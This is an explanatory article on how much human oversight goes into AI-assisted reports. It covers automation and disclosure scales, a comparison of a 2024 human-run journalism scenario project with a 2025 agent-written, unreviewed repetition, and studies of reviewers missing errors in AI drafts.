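# Human oversight in AI-assisted report writing, from an AI-drafted summary to a report no human reviewed

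## What are the levels of human involvement in an AI-assisted report?

Until a few years ago, people wrote every word of the reports that companies, public bodies and research institutes publish. Many organisations now give part of that work to a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The model may tidy the grammar of a finished report, draft its summary or write all of it. The people named on the cover may check every line of the result or never open the file. Human oversight here means whatever people do to find out whether the text is right and to change it where it is wrong.

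AI-assisted reports need human oversight largely because language models hallucinate. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez et al., 2026) defines hallucination as false or nonsensical information that a model presents with high confidence, and explains that it happens because a language model predicts probable text and is not a store of facts. In a report, hallucinations are usually references to articles that do not exist or figures that appear in no source. Models hallucinate much less than they used to, and *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) observes that the references ChatGPT 5.4 supplies are almost all correct. The remaining errors are easy to miss, because someone who has opened forty sound references has little desire to check the next one. People also tend to accept a machine's output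 without the checking they would otherwise do, which psychologists call automation bias.

A language model by itself answers a request with text, while an AI agent carries out a task of many steps and chooses the intermediate steps itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. Given a request for a report, an agent can search the web, download a dataset, write the code to analyse it and turn the results into chapters. Two reports on AI and journalism illustrate the range of human involvement. In 2024, people wrote the report and GPT-4 drafted only the executive summary. In 2025, an AI agent repeated the project and wrote everything except the preface.

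Engineers and lawyers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person takes part somewhere in a system's operation. The phrase is too loose to be much use here, because it covers both a person who typed a one-line request for a report and a specialist who spent a week checking the draft.

### The stages of a report

A report passes through roughly eight stages. Someone sets the question, which also determines what the report will leave out. Someone gathers documents, data and interviews. Analysis turns this material into findings, drafting turns the findings into prose, and summarising condenses the prose into the page or two that busy readers will read instead of the full report. During checking, someone compares the text with the source material. Approval is the decision by a person with authority that the text may go out, and release is publishing or sending it.

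In practice, writers move back and forth between these stages rather than completing them in order. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviews with 15 writers, uses a model of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. The model distinguishes planning, "translating" (turning ideas into sentences), reviewing, and monitoring, which is the writer's running decision about when to switch between the other three. An analyst who struggles to describe a table in a sentence goes back to the table. When an AI does the drafting, the analyst may never run into that difficulty, so someone has to go back to the table at the checking stage.

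In the interviews, writers concerned mainly with content, such as academics, cared most about owning the planning, while creative writers wanted control over wording and revision. Most people who write reports are presumably closer to the academics, so they may not much mind handing over the drafting. But the finding comes from fifteen people, and it covers what writers want to keep, not where errors get in.

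Some of the most explicit records of human involvement at each stage come from science. Agents4Science was a conference at which AI agents served as the main authors and reviewers, with people as co-authors. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers collected the level of AI involvement separately for each stage of the research. The completed checklist in *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on software that schedules revision for learners, shows how much this level can vary within one project. People provided the initial direction and some existing papers, and AI did the rest of the work on the hypothesis. AI analysed and charted the data, and people verified the results. AI then wrote the paper, and people stepped in only for formatting and for tasks that the AI had failed at several times, such as deleting the instructions from the checklist.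 Saying only that "humans verified the analysis" would omit how little they contributed to the writing.

In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a team of AI agents carried three cognitive science studies from the first idea to the manuscript. People launched the experiment by hand, monitored it, and at the end made a cosmetic choice between versions of the figures. The agents did the analysis, charts and drafting without human involvement, and one study produced a 31-page manuscript. Experts later reviewed the manuscripts to judge their quality, not to correct them before release.

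### Reading, correcting, approving, taking responsibility

Even at the checking and approval stages, "someone looked at it" can mean that a person read the text, corrected it, approved it or took responsibility for it. Reading may leave no trace, and a reader without the sources can notice an odd paragraph but will seldom notice a wrong number. Correcting means changing the text, whether that is a comma or a conclusion. A copy-editor can correct every page without considering whether any claim is true. Approving means letting the text go out, with a signature or a click, however much or little the approver has read. Taking responsibility means answering for the text afterwards, for example by retracting it or paying damages. An organisation can be responsible for a text that none of its staff has read. Ultimate legal responsibility for publication is called editorial responsibility.

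It helps to distinguish human review, in which a competent person deliberately examines a text's substance before release, from sign-off, in which a named person approves the text, whether or not they examined it. Laws and organizations' internal rules define this distinction differently.

Scholarly publishing has long expected the people who approve a work to have helped produce it. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, summarise the standard of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author makes a substantial contribution to the work, drafts or critically revises it, approves the final version, and is accountable for its accuracy or integrity. Readers can therefore infer from an author's approval that the author also worked on the paper. AI drafting separates these tasks. The Committee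 on Publication Ethics, whose position Xexéo reports, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. People therefore remain responsible for approving the work and accountable for it even when AI does the drafting and much of the thinking, but this does not guarantee that anyone has read it.

### Scales from automation

Engineers were describing how people and machines share work long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which later writers usually condense to one line per level. The right-hand column below is an invented illustration about deciding what goes into a report's executive summary.

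| Level | What the computer does | The same level for an executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | An analyst writes the summary |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every finding that could go in |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software picks out eight findings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | AI drafts a summary, which the analyst may use or ignore |
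| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | AI inserts its draft once the analyst clicks "accept" |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | AI inserts its draft at 5 p.m. unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | AI inserts its draft and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The analyst finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the program so determines | A notice goes out only for changes that the software rates as major |
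| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | The analyst has no part in the summary at all |

The scale measures who chooses, who acts, and how much the system tells the person. For reports, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because at level 6 the system starts treating the person's silence as consent rather than refusal. The scale doesn't measure attention, so an analyst who clicks "accept" after an hour with the sources and one who clicks it in a hurry are both at level 5.

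A single level of automation also describes one decision better than it describes a long piece of work. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work of an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, so a system has a profile instead of a single number. A department might let an agent search for documents unsupervised, do the analysis by hand, argue out the recommendations in a meeting, and let software publish the file. The weak spot in this profile is the search, because nobody in the department would know which documents it had missed. Drafting fits the four functions badly. It looks like carrying out a decision already made, yet nearly every sentence of a report involves a choice about what to emphasise or how certain to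 sound.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The essay treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a highly capable agent that has to ask before every action has low autonomy. It then describes five roles for the user and illustrates each with the same request, which results in a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

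As an operator, the user plans and does the work while the agent suggests search queries, summarises documents on request and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan drafted by the agent. The agent then reads and summarises existing reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. The user can rewrite the agent's contributions or take over, for instance if the agent starts inventing references. As a consultant, the user has less control. The agent leads, asks which literature to explore further and asks the user to check its references. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit anything directly. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, but otherwise waits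 for the finished report.

The word "approver" can be misread as someone who approves the finished report. In the essay's example, the approver supplies a password and an access key for an analysis tool, and confirms that the report should be a bulleted document. None of this requires reading the report. The essay raises the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, but even an attentive approver may not review the report, because the approvals concern steps in the work. The scale also doesn't cover what happens after the agent delivers the report. Someone may spend a week correcting a report that an observer received, or may publish, without a second look, one that a collaborator helped to make. The essay also allows the user to be another AI, so an agent can have an approver with no human involved.

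The essay's one argument for leaving people out is that when the material is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors by intervening that the agent would have avoided. The essay offers this as a possibility and gives no measurements, but it is a fair reason not to assume that more involvement always makes a better report.

### Scales made for writing

Goumiri and colleagues modeled their proposed REAL Rating on the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. Level 0 is work without AI. Level 1 covers spelling and grammar tools. Level 2 covers using AI for brainstorming, outlines and summaries of outside material, while a person writes the final text. At Level 3, the work includes some AI-generated components, but they do not alter its core meaning. At Level 4, the AI's share is comparable to a human co-author's. Level 5 applies when AI generated the whole work from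 prompts or when someone copied an entire document from a language model, "regardless of subsequent human editing".

That last phrase means the scale measures how much AI was used. A report that three specialists took apart and rebuilt from an AI draft is rated Level 5, the same as one that nobody opened. Goumiri and colleagues' own examples are slightly inconsistent with this, because they also differ in the amount of human review, which the definition leaves out. Their Level 4 research project requires "intensive validation and editing" by people, while in their Level 5 example people only set the initial parameters and check the formatting. They also describe each level as riskier than the last, with hallucination among the risks. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a well-checked Level 5 text could easily contain fewer errors than a careless Level 4 one.

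Teachers' scales set out how much AI a student may use. *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework* (2024) describes the AI Assessment Scale by Perkins, Furze and colleagues, which has five levels from no AI to full AI. Because it covers only what is permitted, it doesn't show how a particular text was produced. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) sets the permitted level separately for each component of an assignment. At one of its four levels, the student uses AI to complete the component and then personally verifies that the output is correct. It is unusual for a level to include verification, and this makes the scale more relevant to human oversight.

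*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) uses two explicit degrees of human involvement in its survey. Involvement is high when the author provides most of the contribution and initiative and closely supervises and verifies the AI's output, and low when the AI provides most of the contribution and the author checks loosely. Each definition combines how much the author contributes with how closely the author checks, so neither covers a report that AI writes almost entirely and people then verify closely. That may be the most interesting case for organisations that publish reports.

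### Whether one scale is enough

Several writers conclude that a single scale from "none" to "complete" cannot work. Hutson (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Writing*, proposes separate axes for content generation, structural assistance, creative input and analytical contribution. For example, suppose AI proposes the chapter structure and main argument of one report, and a person writes every sentence. For a second report, a person does the analysis and dictates the argument point by point, and AI writes the sentences. The second report would rank higher for AI involvement on most scales, though AI may have contributed more of the thinking in the first.

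Wan, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *CoCo Matrix*, give some idea of how these arrangements are distributed. They borrow two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ), is high when many outcomes are about equally likely, and they use it for how open and varied the writing is. Information gain, IG(T, a) = H(T) − H(T | a), is the drop in uncertainty about T once one learns a, and they use it for how much a contribution changes the content. High and low values of each give four kinds of co-writing, among which Wan and colleagues sorted 34 published systems:

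- In 16 systems the writer leads the planning and the AI turns the plan into text (high entropy, high gain).
- In 7 the AI widens the range of ideas or styles around something the writer has supplied (high entropy, low gain).
- In 9 the AI gives specific feedback and the writer revises (low entropy, low gain).
- In 2 the system leads the planning and the writer does the wording (low entropy, high gain).

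The formulas make the sorting look more precise than it is, since it depends on how the researchers coded published papers. But the last kind is a useful test for any label. Of its two systems, Heteroglossia collects story ideas from crowd workers, while Sparks generates sentences to inspire people who write about science. What people write after using Sparks is human-written in the ordinary sense, even when the idea came from a machine.

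Xexéo goes furthest, arguing that "no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions". He describes any stretch of text, from a paragraph to a whole document, by three core facets. Form records how heavily an existing text was reworked, from F0 for no change to F4 for restructuring the whole. Generation records how the text was produced, from G0 for fully human writing to G5 for a structured pipeline of several steps. Evaluation records how the text was checked: E0 means no checks, E1 automated tools only, E2 human review of selected parts or aspects, E3 human review of the entire text, and E4 review in several stages or by independent experts. Three optional facets cover why the author used AI, who controlled the process and whether it can be reconstructed. Xexéo rates his own article F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. This means AI generated the article through a long conversation that the author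 guided, the whole text was restructured, AI also helped with the concepts, a person reviewed all of it, and partial records survive.

The separate Evaluation facet is the valuable part for oversight because, as Xexéo puts it, "a polished text is not necessarily a reviewed text". Even E3 records only that a person went over everything, not whether they opened the sources.

The objection to a detailed code such as "F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2" is that nobody will read it on a cover. Xexéo partly concedes this. He expects more facets to mean more decisions for the author, and so more inconsistency, fatigue and false precision, which is why he requires only the three core facets. Goumiri and colleagues want one number on the title page, where readers will see it before they start. Like nearly all these schemes, their rating depends on honest reporting by the author, and an experiment by Fang and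 colleagues is discouraging on that point. They gave 727 participants hypothetical reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer should disclose the use of AI. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure even more necessary, while writers thought it less so. Writers who let the AI lead are therefore likely to be the least willing to fill in a disclosure form, although theirs are the forms readers most want to see, and a long form will not make them more willing.

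A short label may therefore be useful if it records whether a competent person examined the report's substance, since that is mainly what a reader needs to know to decide how far to trust it. The REAL number does not show this. The stage-by-stage detail can go into a disclosure note, which briefly states which parts AI wrote and what people did to them.

### Four working labels and one invented report

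The four levels described here have working labels that don't come from any established standard. In an assisted report, people write the report and AI drafts a limited part, such as the executive summary, which people then edit. In an edited draft, AI drafts the whole text, and people check its substance and change it before release. In an approved draft, AI also drafts the whole text, but a person signs it off with little or no change. In an unreviewed report, AI produces the report and nobody checks its substance before release. People may still have set its question, written the prompts or added a human preface, which explains how AI wrote the report and how to read it.

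Suppose a city housing department wants a 40-page report on damp in the 1,200 flats it lets, with 38 pages of findings and a two-page executive summary. This example is invented.

| Stage | Assisted report | Edited draft | Approved draft | Unreviewed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Director and analysts | Director and analysts | Director | Director, in a one-paragraph prompt |
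| Gathering material | Analysts collect inspection records and interview tenants | Analysts supply the records; an agent searches for research on damp | Agent, starting from the records | Agent, starting from the records |
| Analysis | Analysts | AI, after which an analyst recounts from the records | AI | AI |
| Drafting | Analysts write 38 pages | AI writes 38 pages | AI writes 38 pages | AI writes 38 pages |
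| Summarising | AI drafts two pages | AI | AI | AI |
| Checking | An analyst compares the summary with the findings; a colleague checks the findings | Two analysts open every source and rewrite a chapter | Director reads the summary and corrects a street name | Software checks spelling and links |
| Approval | Director signs after reading | Director signs after hearing from the analysts | Director signs | Nobody; the agent has standing permission |
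| Release | Press officer | Press officer | Press officer | Agent posts the file on the website |

We can follow one mistake through the columns. Inspectors found damp in 180 of the 1,200 flats, or 15 per cent. They went back to 60 of those flats and recorded damp a second time. A program that counts records instead of flats gets 240, or 20 per cent.

In the assisted report, the analysts do the counting, and they know about the second visits because they deal with the inspectors every week. They could still make mistakes. The AI might also garble the figure in the summary, but the analyst has only two pages to check against the rest of the report. In the edited draft, the wrong figure is in the text from the start. An analyst who recounts from the records will find it, but one who only improves the sentences will not, because the chapter, the table and the summary all give 20 per cent. The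 director who signs the approved draft would miss it too, because the summary reads well and matches the findings. With the unreviewed report, the first person who could object is someone outside the department, perhaps a tenant who has seen the original records.

The example also shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of review. An analyst could rewrite every sentence of the AI draft for style without examining any of its claims, and the result would not count as an edited draft. If the director had spent a week with the records and found nothing to correct, the report would have received a thorough human review but would still be an approved draft, because a person signed it with little change. The label therefore doesn't indicate how carefully the signatory reviewed the report. The REAL scale distinguishes even less, since it places the edited, approved and unreviewed versions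 all at Level 5. Xexéo's Evaluation facet would separate them better. The edited draft belongs at E3 or E4 and the unreviewed report at E0 or E1, while an approved draft could fall almost anywhere, depending on what the signatory did.

A short disclosure note can supply what the label leaves out, which is what people checked. For the edited draft, the department could write: "AI drafted this report. One analyst recounted the figures from the inspection records, and two analysts opened every source." For the approved draft, it might be tempted to write: "AI drafted this report. The director of housing approved it." Both notes are true, but a tenant can learn what people checked only from the note on the edited draft.

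## What changed when AI repeated a report project first done by people?

The two reports on AI and journalism followed the same design, which people carried out in 2024 and an AI agent carried out in 2025, so it is fairly easy to see who did what at each stage. There is little evidence on whether the agent did the work as well as the people did.

### The 2024 project

Open Society Foundations, an international grant-maker, funded the first project, "AI in Journalism Futures", to explore how AI might change the way societies inform themselves over the next five to 15 years. David Caswell, formerly of BBC News Labs, was the lead consultant and wrote the report with Shuwei Fang, an associate director at the foundations.

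The project used scenario planning. Caswell and Fang (2024) explain in *AI in Journalism Futures* that scenario planners identify the "driving forces" already at work and describe several futures they could plausibly lead to, instead of trying to predict the future. Planners also look for "weak signals", small developments that may show that one of those futures has begun. The method grew out of defence planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell developed it further in the 1970s.

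The organisers began with an open call from 26 January to 23 February 2024, in which anyone could submit a 300-word "mini-scenario" in any language. They received 880 usable scenarios from about 70 countries, weighted heavily towards countries outside Europe and the United States. More than half of the applicants worked in journalism or close to it.

Seven outside judges and the organising team then chose 40 applicants without knowing who had written what, and invited another 20 people as guests. The organisers asked the participants to expand their ideas into documents of about 1,000 words and to focus more on the driving forces. They received 45 documents and extracted 102 distinct forces from them, such as the decline of advertising and growing dependence on the companies that supply AI, which they sorted into 23 categories.

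About 60 people met for two days in April at a castle in Piedmont, in northern Italy. Robert Bood, a professional scenario planner, helped design and run the workshop. Participants worked in small groups whose membership changed, and the organisers deliberately grouped people who disagreed with each other. One of the final scenarios, in which AI acquires power of its own, came up only late in the workshop, after participants were repeatedly asked what everyone was missing.

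A common way to finish such a project is to take two driving forces as the axes of a two-by-two grid and write a scenario for each quadrant. Caswell and Fang used affinity mapping instead, which means sorting similar ideas into clusters, and the participants commented on the clusters as they took shape. The result was five scenarios:

- **Machines in the Middle:** AI gathers information from its sources and turns it into news for each consumer, largely without journalists.
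- **Power Flows to Those Who Know Your Needs:** once AI can produce any kind of news, power goes to whoever knows what each person wants.
- **Omniscience for Me, Noise for You:** AI makes some people far better informed and leaves others with a degraded or manipulative supply of information.
- **AI with Its Own Agency and Power:** people hand over decisions bit by bit until nobody meaningfully controls the flow of information.
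- **AI on a Leash:** regulators or consumers restrict AI so much that many of its benefits and harms never arrive.

### The one page that AI wrote

The 2024 publication was an assisted report. GPT-4 wrote the executive summary from the completed draft, and Caswell and Fang edited it lightly. They disclosed this in a note under the summary, adding that they had not used AI anywhere else in the report.

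GPT-4's summary reads well but leaves out the workshop's 20 invited guests. According to its text, the open call produced short scenarios from 880 participants, "from which 40 were selected to participate" in the workshop, so someone who reads only the summary will conclude that everyone there had won a place. The list of participants at the back of the report includes six of the seven outside judges and three members of the foundations' own staff. The omission matters because Caswell and Fang treat the choice of participants as key to any scenario project and present the open competition as what made theirs unusual.

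GPT-4's sentence is true, which may be why it survived the edit. Caswell and Fang knew about the guests better than anyone, but a light edit tends to catch errors rather than missing facts. The summary is also slightly milder than the report. It describes AI systems working with "minimal human oversight", whereas the chapter on that scenario describes an information system with no meaningful human oversight. This could be called a paraphrase, but the difference is central to the scenario.

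An online catalogue entry for Open Society Foundations' *AI in Journalism Futures* (2024) now uses GPT-4's summary, including the sentence about the 40, as its description.

### The 2025 repetition

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and an AI agent, ChatGPT's Agent Mode. According to Caswell (2025) in *A Human-written Preface*, the organisers then used Agent Mode to repeat the whole project, with money from the Tinius Trust, a Norwegian media owner. With significant help from GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5, people wrote 12 prompts that followed the steps of the 2024 project and submitted them one after another. The agent decided what to do within each stage, and Caswell thinks it probably carried out thousands of tasks.

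The agent worked with simulated people instead of real participants: 1,000 "personas" (invented characters the model writes as) and 20 "digital twins" (imitations of particular real people). It then wrote the report, including the headings, the acknowledgements and a critique of the project's own design. People formatted the text to look like the 2024 report, added a one-page preface and published the agent's first run word for word. Caswell acknowledges that the report contains some hallucinations and errors.

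| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People devised the steps, the call and the guidance for participants | People turned the 2024 steps into 12 prompts, with help from GPT-5 Pro |
| Raw material | 880 applicants wrote short scenarios | Agent, using 1,000 personas and 20 digital twins |
| Selection | Outside judges and organisers | Agent |
| Longer scenarios | Participants wrote 45 | Agent |
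| Driving forces | Organisers extracted and grouped 102 | Agent |
| Discussion | About 60 people over two days, with a facilitator | Agent, simulating the participants |
| Final scenarios | Caswell and Fang, with comments from participants | Agent |
| Main report | Caswell and Fang | Agent |
| Executive summary | GPT-4, then a light human edit | Agent |
| Critique of the project | Participants and organisers | Agent |
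| Correcting the text | Caswell and Fang | Nobody |
| Layout | People | People, in the style of 2024 |
| Preface | None | People |

The 2025 report was published without human review. Someone may have read enough of it to notice errors, or may have only assumed it had some, but nobody corrected them. The critique in the report does not replace human review, because the agent that carried out the project also assessed it.

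### How exact was the repetition?

Caswell calls the 2025 project an "exact like-for-like repetition". The steps were the same, but the numbers differed. The project used 1,000 personas in place of the 880 people who had sent in usable scenarios, and 20 digital twins in place of the roughly 60 people who had gone to Italy. The twins may have stood in for the 20 invited guests, though Caswell does not say so.

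A bigger difference is that the agent had less to work out for itself. Caswell and Fang wrote in 2024 that distilling the views of almost 1,000 people had included designing the project, framing the call, setting the criteria for the winners and writing the guidance for the longer scenarios, as well as the analysis at the end. By 2025 people had made most of those decisions and knew that they led to a publishable report, so the agent was given a tested method. A transport authority that wanted a first report on the future of rural buses would have no such method to give an agent, and developing one might be the hardest part of the job.

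The agent may also have had access to the original report, which Open Society Foundations published in August 2024. The Tinius Digest (2024), a monthly round-up of media research, covered the report's five scenarios the same month. Either text could have been in GPT-5's training data, and an agent that can browse the web could have found both during the run. Caswell's description of the method does not rule this out.

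Any resemblance between the two sets of scenarios would therefore be hard to interpret. Caswell's preface describes the procedure and leaves the 2025 scenarios to the report that follows. If those scenarios closely matched the five from Piedmont, the agent might have derived them from the same driving forces or copied them, or the model and the people in Italy might both have relied on ideas already common in the trade press. If the agent's scenarios were quite different, that could be a sign of originality or of error. Neither set can be checked against a correct one, because scenario planners do not claim to predict anything and the period they considered runs until 2039.

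Some applicants to the 2024 project, the one done by people, also used generative AI. Fewer than ten of the 880 said they had, and the rules neither encouraged nor prohibited it, but Caswell and Fang suspected from the style and content of the entries that many more had used it. This is consistent with their note that AI wrote only the report's summary, since the note doesn't cover the submissions. But Caswell's later description of the 2024 process as "entirely manual" is too strong, and some of the ideas that reached the workshop may have started in a language model.

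There was also only one run of each kind. A different 60 people would presumably have produced somewhat different scenarios, and so would a second run of the agent. Publishing the first run protects against cherry-picking but doesn't show how much the results vary.

### What simulated participants cannot supply

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review of how computing researchers use scenario methods, found that the most common reason for building scenarios was to gather the needs and values of the people affected. A persona has no needs of its own, and the text in its name is the model's prediction of what such a person would write. The prediction may be good, but the only way to check is to ask real people.

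Much of what Caswell and Fang learned in 2024 was about the participants. Nearly all agreed that AI would transform the supply of information, but most could not describe how, and they tended to propose small variations on the present. Journalists judged the scenarios mainly by who would gain or lose power, while technologists thought more about the value for audiences. The evidence on technologists comes largely from about 20 conversations during recruitment, and Caswell and Fang regard some of it as anecdotal. After the workshop, many participants also reported that the small groups had been more daring in private than in their presentations to the whole room. If 1,000 AI personas all agreed that AI will transform the news, that would be evidence about GPT-5 rather than about people.

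Some participants contributed first-hand knowledge. One described a tool that her newsroom, the Colombian outlet Cuestión Pública, uses to add background to breaking news and turn it into social media threads. A model can repeat such an example if somebody has published it, but it has no first-hand experience of working in a newsroom.

The workshop was also meant to get people in journalism talking about long-term change, which was one of the project's two main aims. Several participants said afterwards that they were relieved to find others who expected extreme changes, and many wanted a third day for open conversation. Simulating the discussion doesn't serve this aim, even if the resulting report is good.

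However, the 2024 participants were not a representative sample. The organisers tried to recruit people from technology companies and mostly failed. Participants also noticed the absence of regulators, and one compared the exercise to asking a 15th-century scribe what movable type would do to the world. An organiser using an AI agent can add 200 simulated software engineers and 50 simulated regulators with a one-sentence instruction. Their answers would come from the model rather than from real engineers and regulators, but they might still raise possibilities that a group of journalists would miss.

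The objection's seriousness depends on how the scenarios are used. If an editor wants to test a five-year plan against a set of possible futures, an agent's ideas can be as useful as anyone's. But Caswell and Fang also presented the 2024 report as a "rough consensus of the participants". A foundation might give that report weight because informed people from many countries had reached the consensus through debate, but it would not have that reason to give weight to the 2025 report.

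### The case for the experiment

Caswell repeated the project to show the news industry how much more capable AI had become within a year, not to learn more about what journalists think. He argues that casual users had not noticed the change because earlier models were already good enough for most ordinary tasks. A convincing demonstration needed a long, intricate project that people had already done, so that readers could compare the two versions. In 2024, he had found it "miraculous" that GPT-4 could summarise a long report well enough to need only light editing.

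Publishing the first run unedited suits its purpose as a demonstration. If people had corrected the report, nobody could tell how much of its quality was due to the agent. Errors that would be faults in an ordinary report are useful information here, at least for readers who know they are reading a demonstration. Caswell also published all the prompts, so others can repeat the exercise.

There is also a practical argument for using an agent, since a small newsroom might otherwise have no scenarios at all. The 2024 project took more than six months and was, in Caswell's words, "large, complex and expensive". *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, points out that smaller organisations and public bodies seldom do structured scenario planning, which is mostly done by organisations with dedicated foresight teams. It also lists weaknesses of the usual workshop, which considers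 only a limited number of factors, produces three to five narratives and can reflect its experts' biases. A faithful repetition of a workshop copies these limits along with the steps, so it is a poor way to show what automation could add.

Caswell is persuasive on the narrow claim that an agent in 2025 could take a project of this length from the first prompt to a finished report, with people doing little more than submitting the next prompt. He is less well placed to judge whether the result was as good as the original, since he co-wrote one report and helped to run the other. He has also argued, in *On the cusp of abundance*, that AI could improve the news for its audiences. The funder, the Tinius Trust, has an interest in the industry too. A Reuters Institute interview, *AI expert Agnes Stenbom*, describes the trust as the creation of the largest shareholder in the media group Schibsted,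 which had an employee at the 2024 workshop. There is no sign that any of this distorted the result, but it makes an independent opinion more valuable, and no blind or outside assessment of the comparison is known.

Such an assessment need not be expensive. Experienced scenario planners could read both sets of scenarios in the same format, without knowing which came from people, and rate their plausibility and usefulness. Somebody else would have to check the facts and sources, because a vivid scenario can rest on an invented example. Running the agent five or ten times without web access would show how much the scenarios vary and remove one of the two ways it could have copied the originals. Another useful test would be to ask the model for five scenarios in a single prompt, with no personas, judges or simulated workshop. If the planners rated those just as highly, the 1,000 personas would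 have made the output longer but not much better.

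## What does human editing catch, and what does it miss?

Caswell and Fang knew the project as well as anyone, but their light edit of GPT-4's summary left in a true sentence that didn't indicate there were 20 invited guests. Most people who check an AI draft know its subject less well. The faults they catch depend a good deal on the kind they are looking for.

Editing for style changes how a text reads. Checking facts and sources means comparing a claim with its source, such as a record, a dataset or a cited article. Testing the reasoning means asking whether a conclusion follows from the facts, even if the facts are all correct. Noticing what is absent means thinking of what the text should contain but doesn't.

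Suppose the invented housing department's AI draft says that damp is twice as common in flats without extractor fans, and recommends fitting fans. A style editor might cut the passage from 40 words to 20. A fact-checker would confirm the figure against the inspection records. Only a more suspicious reader would ask whether the flats without fans are also the oldest, in which case fans may not help much. Only someone who knows the department would ask why the report never mentions last year's roof survey. If nobody asks those last two questions, the department could spend its money on the wrong repair, even though the passage is well written and factually correct.

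An editor can see a clumsy phrase or a footnote and act on it. But nothing on the page alerts the editor to the roof survey, and the editor often can't tell a weak inference from a strong one just by reading it.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Some hospitals now let AI draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. The doctor edits the draft and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested how well this check works in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMed Project's digest of the study, they recruited 20 primary-care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies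 were "sent".

On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70 per cent that they were accurate.

A second digest, from the medical reference service epocrates, reports that physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. That is seven to nine physicians per draft, while 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with the error. So several physicians edited each faulty draft without fixing the error, and anyone counting edits would have recorded their replies as reviewed.

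The study used only four faulty drafts, and no patient was waiting for an answer, so the exact rate may not carry over to a real clinic. The study shows that this kind of review is unreliable at catching errors, but it doesn't show that patients would get worse replies than before, because it had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong information from a machine and to overlook problems the machine has missed, according to the research summarised in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both mistakes in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these participants missed it more often than those who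 had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it although the instruments contradicted it.

An earlier experiment more closely resembles checking a good draft. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third. People noticed far more of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed the same. People pay less attention to a system that performs consistently, so an editor who finds the first 50 claims in an AI draft correct is likely to check the rest less closely.

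Anchoring is a related effect, in which a starting value pulls a later judgement towards it. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, though everyone could see that the number had nothing to do with the question. An editor has much better reason to be influenced by a draft than by a wheel, so the draft's influence is probably harder to resist.

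There is some evidence of that pull in writing. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases and, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. For five of the six, the edited notes were closer to the AI drafts than to the notes they had written themselves. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, the edited notes averaged 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physicians' own notes. Some of this similarity is expected, since people who edit a text usually keep most of it. The physicians may also have kept the draft's version because it was better.

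Opinions are a cleaner test of human editing, because a writer can't look up the right one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people who wrote an essay without AI with people who relied heavily on a language model. The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9 per cent higher among those who relied on the model. The study interprets this to mean that the essays didn't express what their writers thought. Some writers may instead have changed their minds, but either way, many kept a conclusion they could have rewritten.

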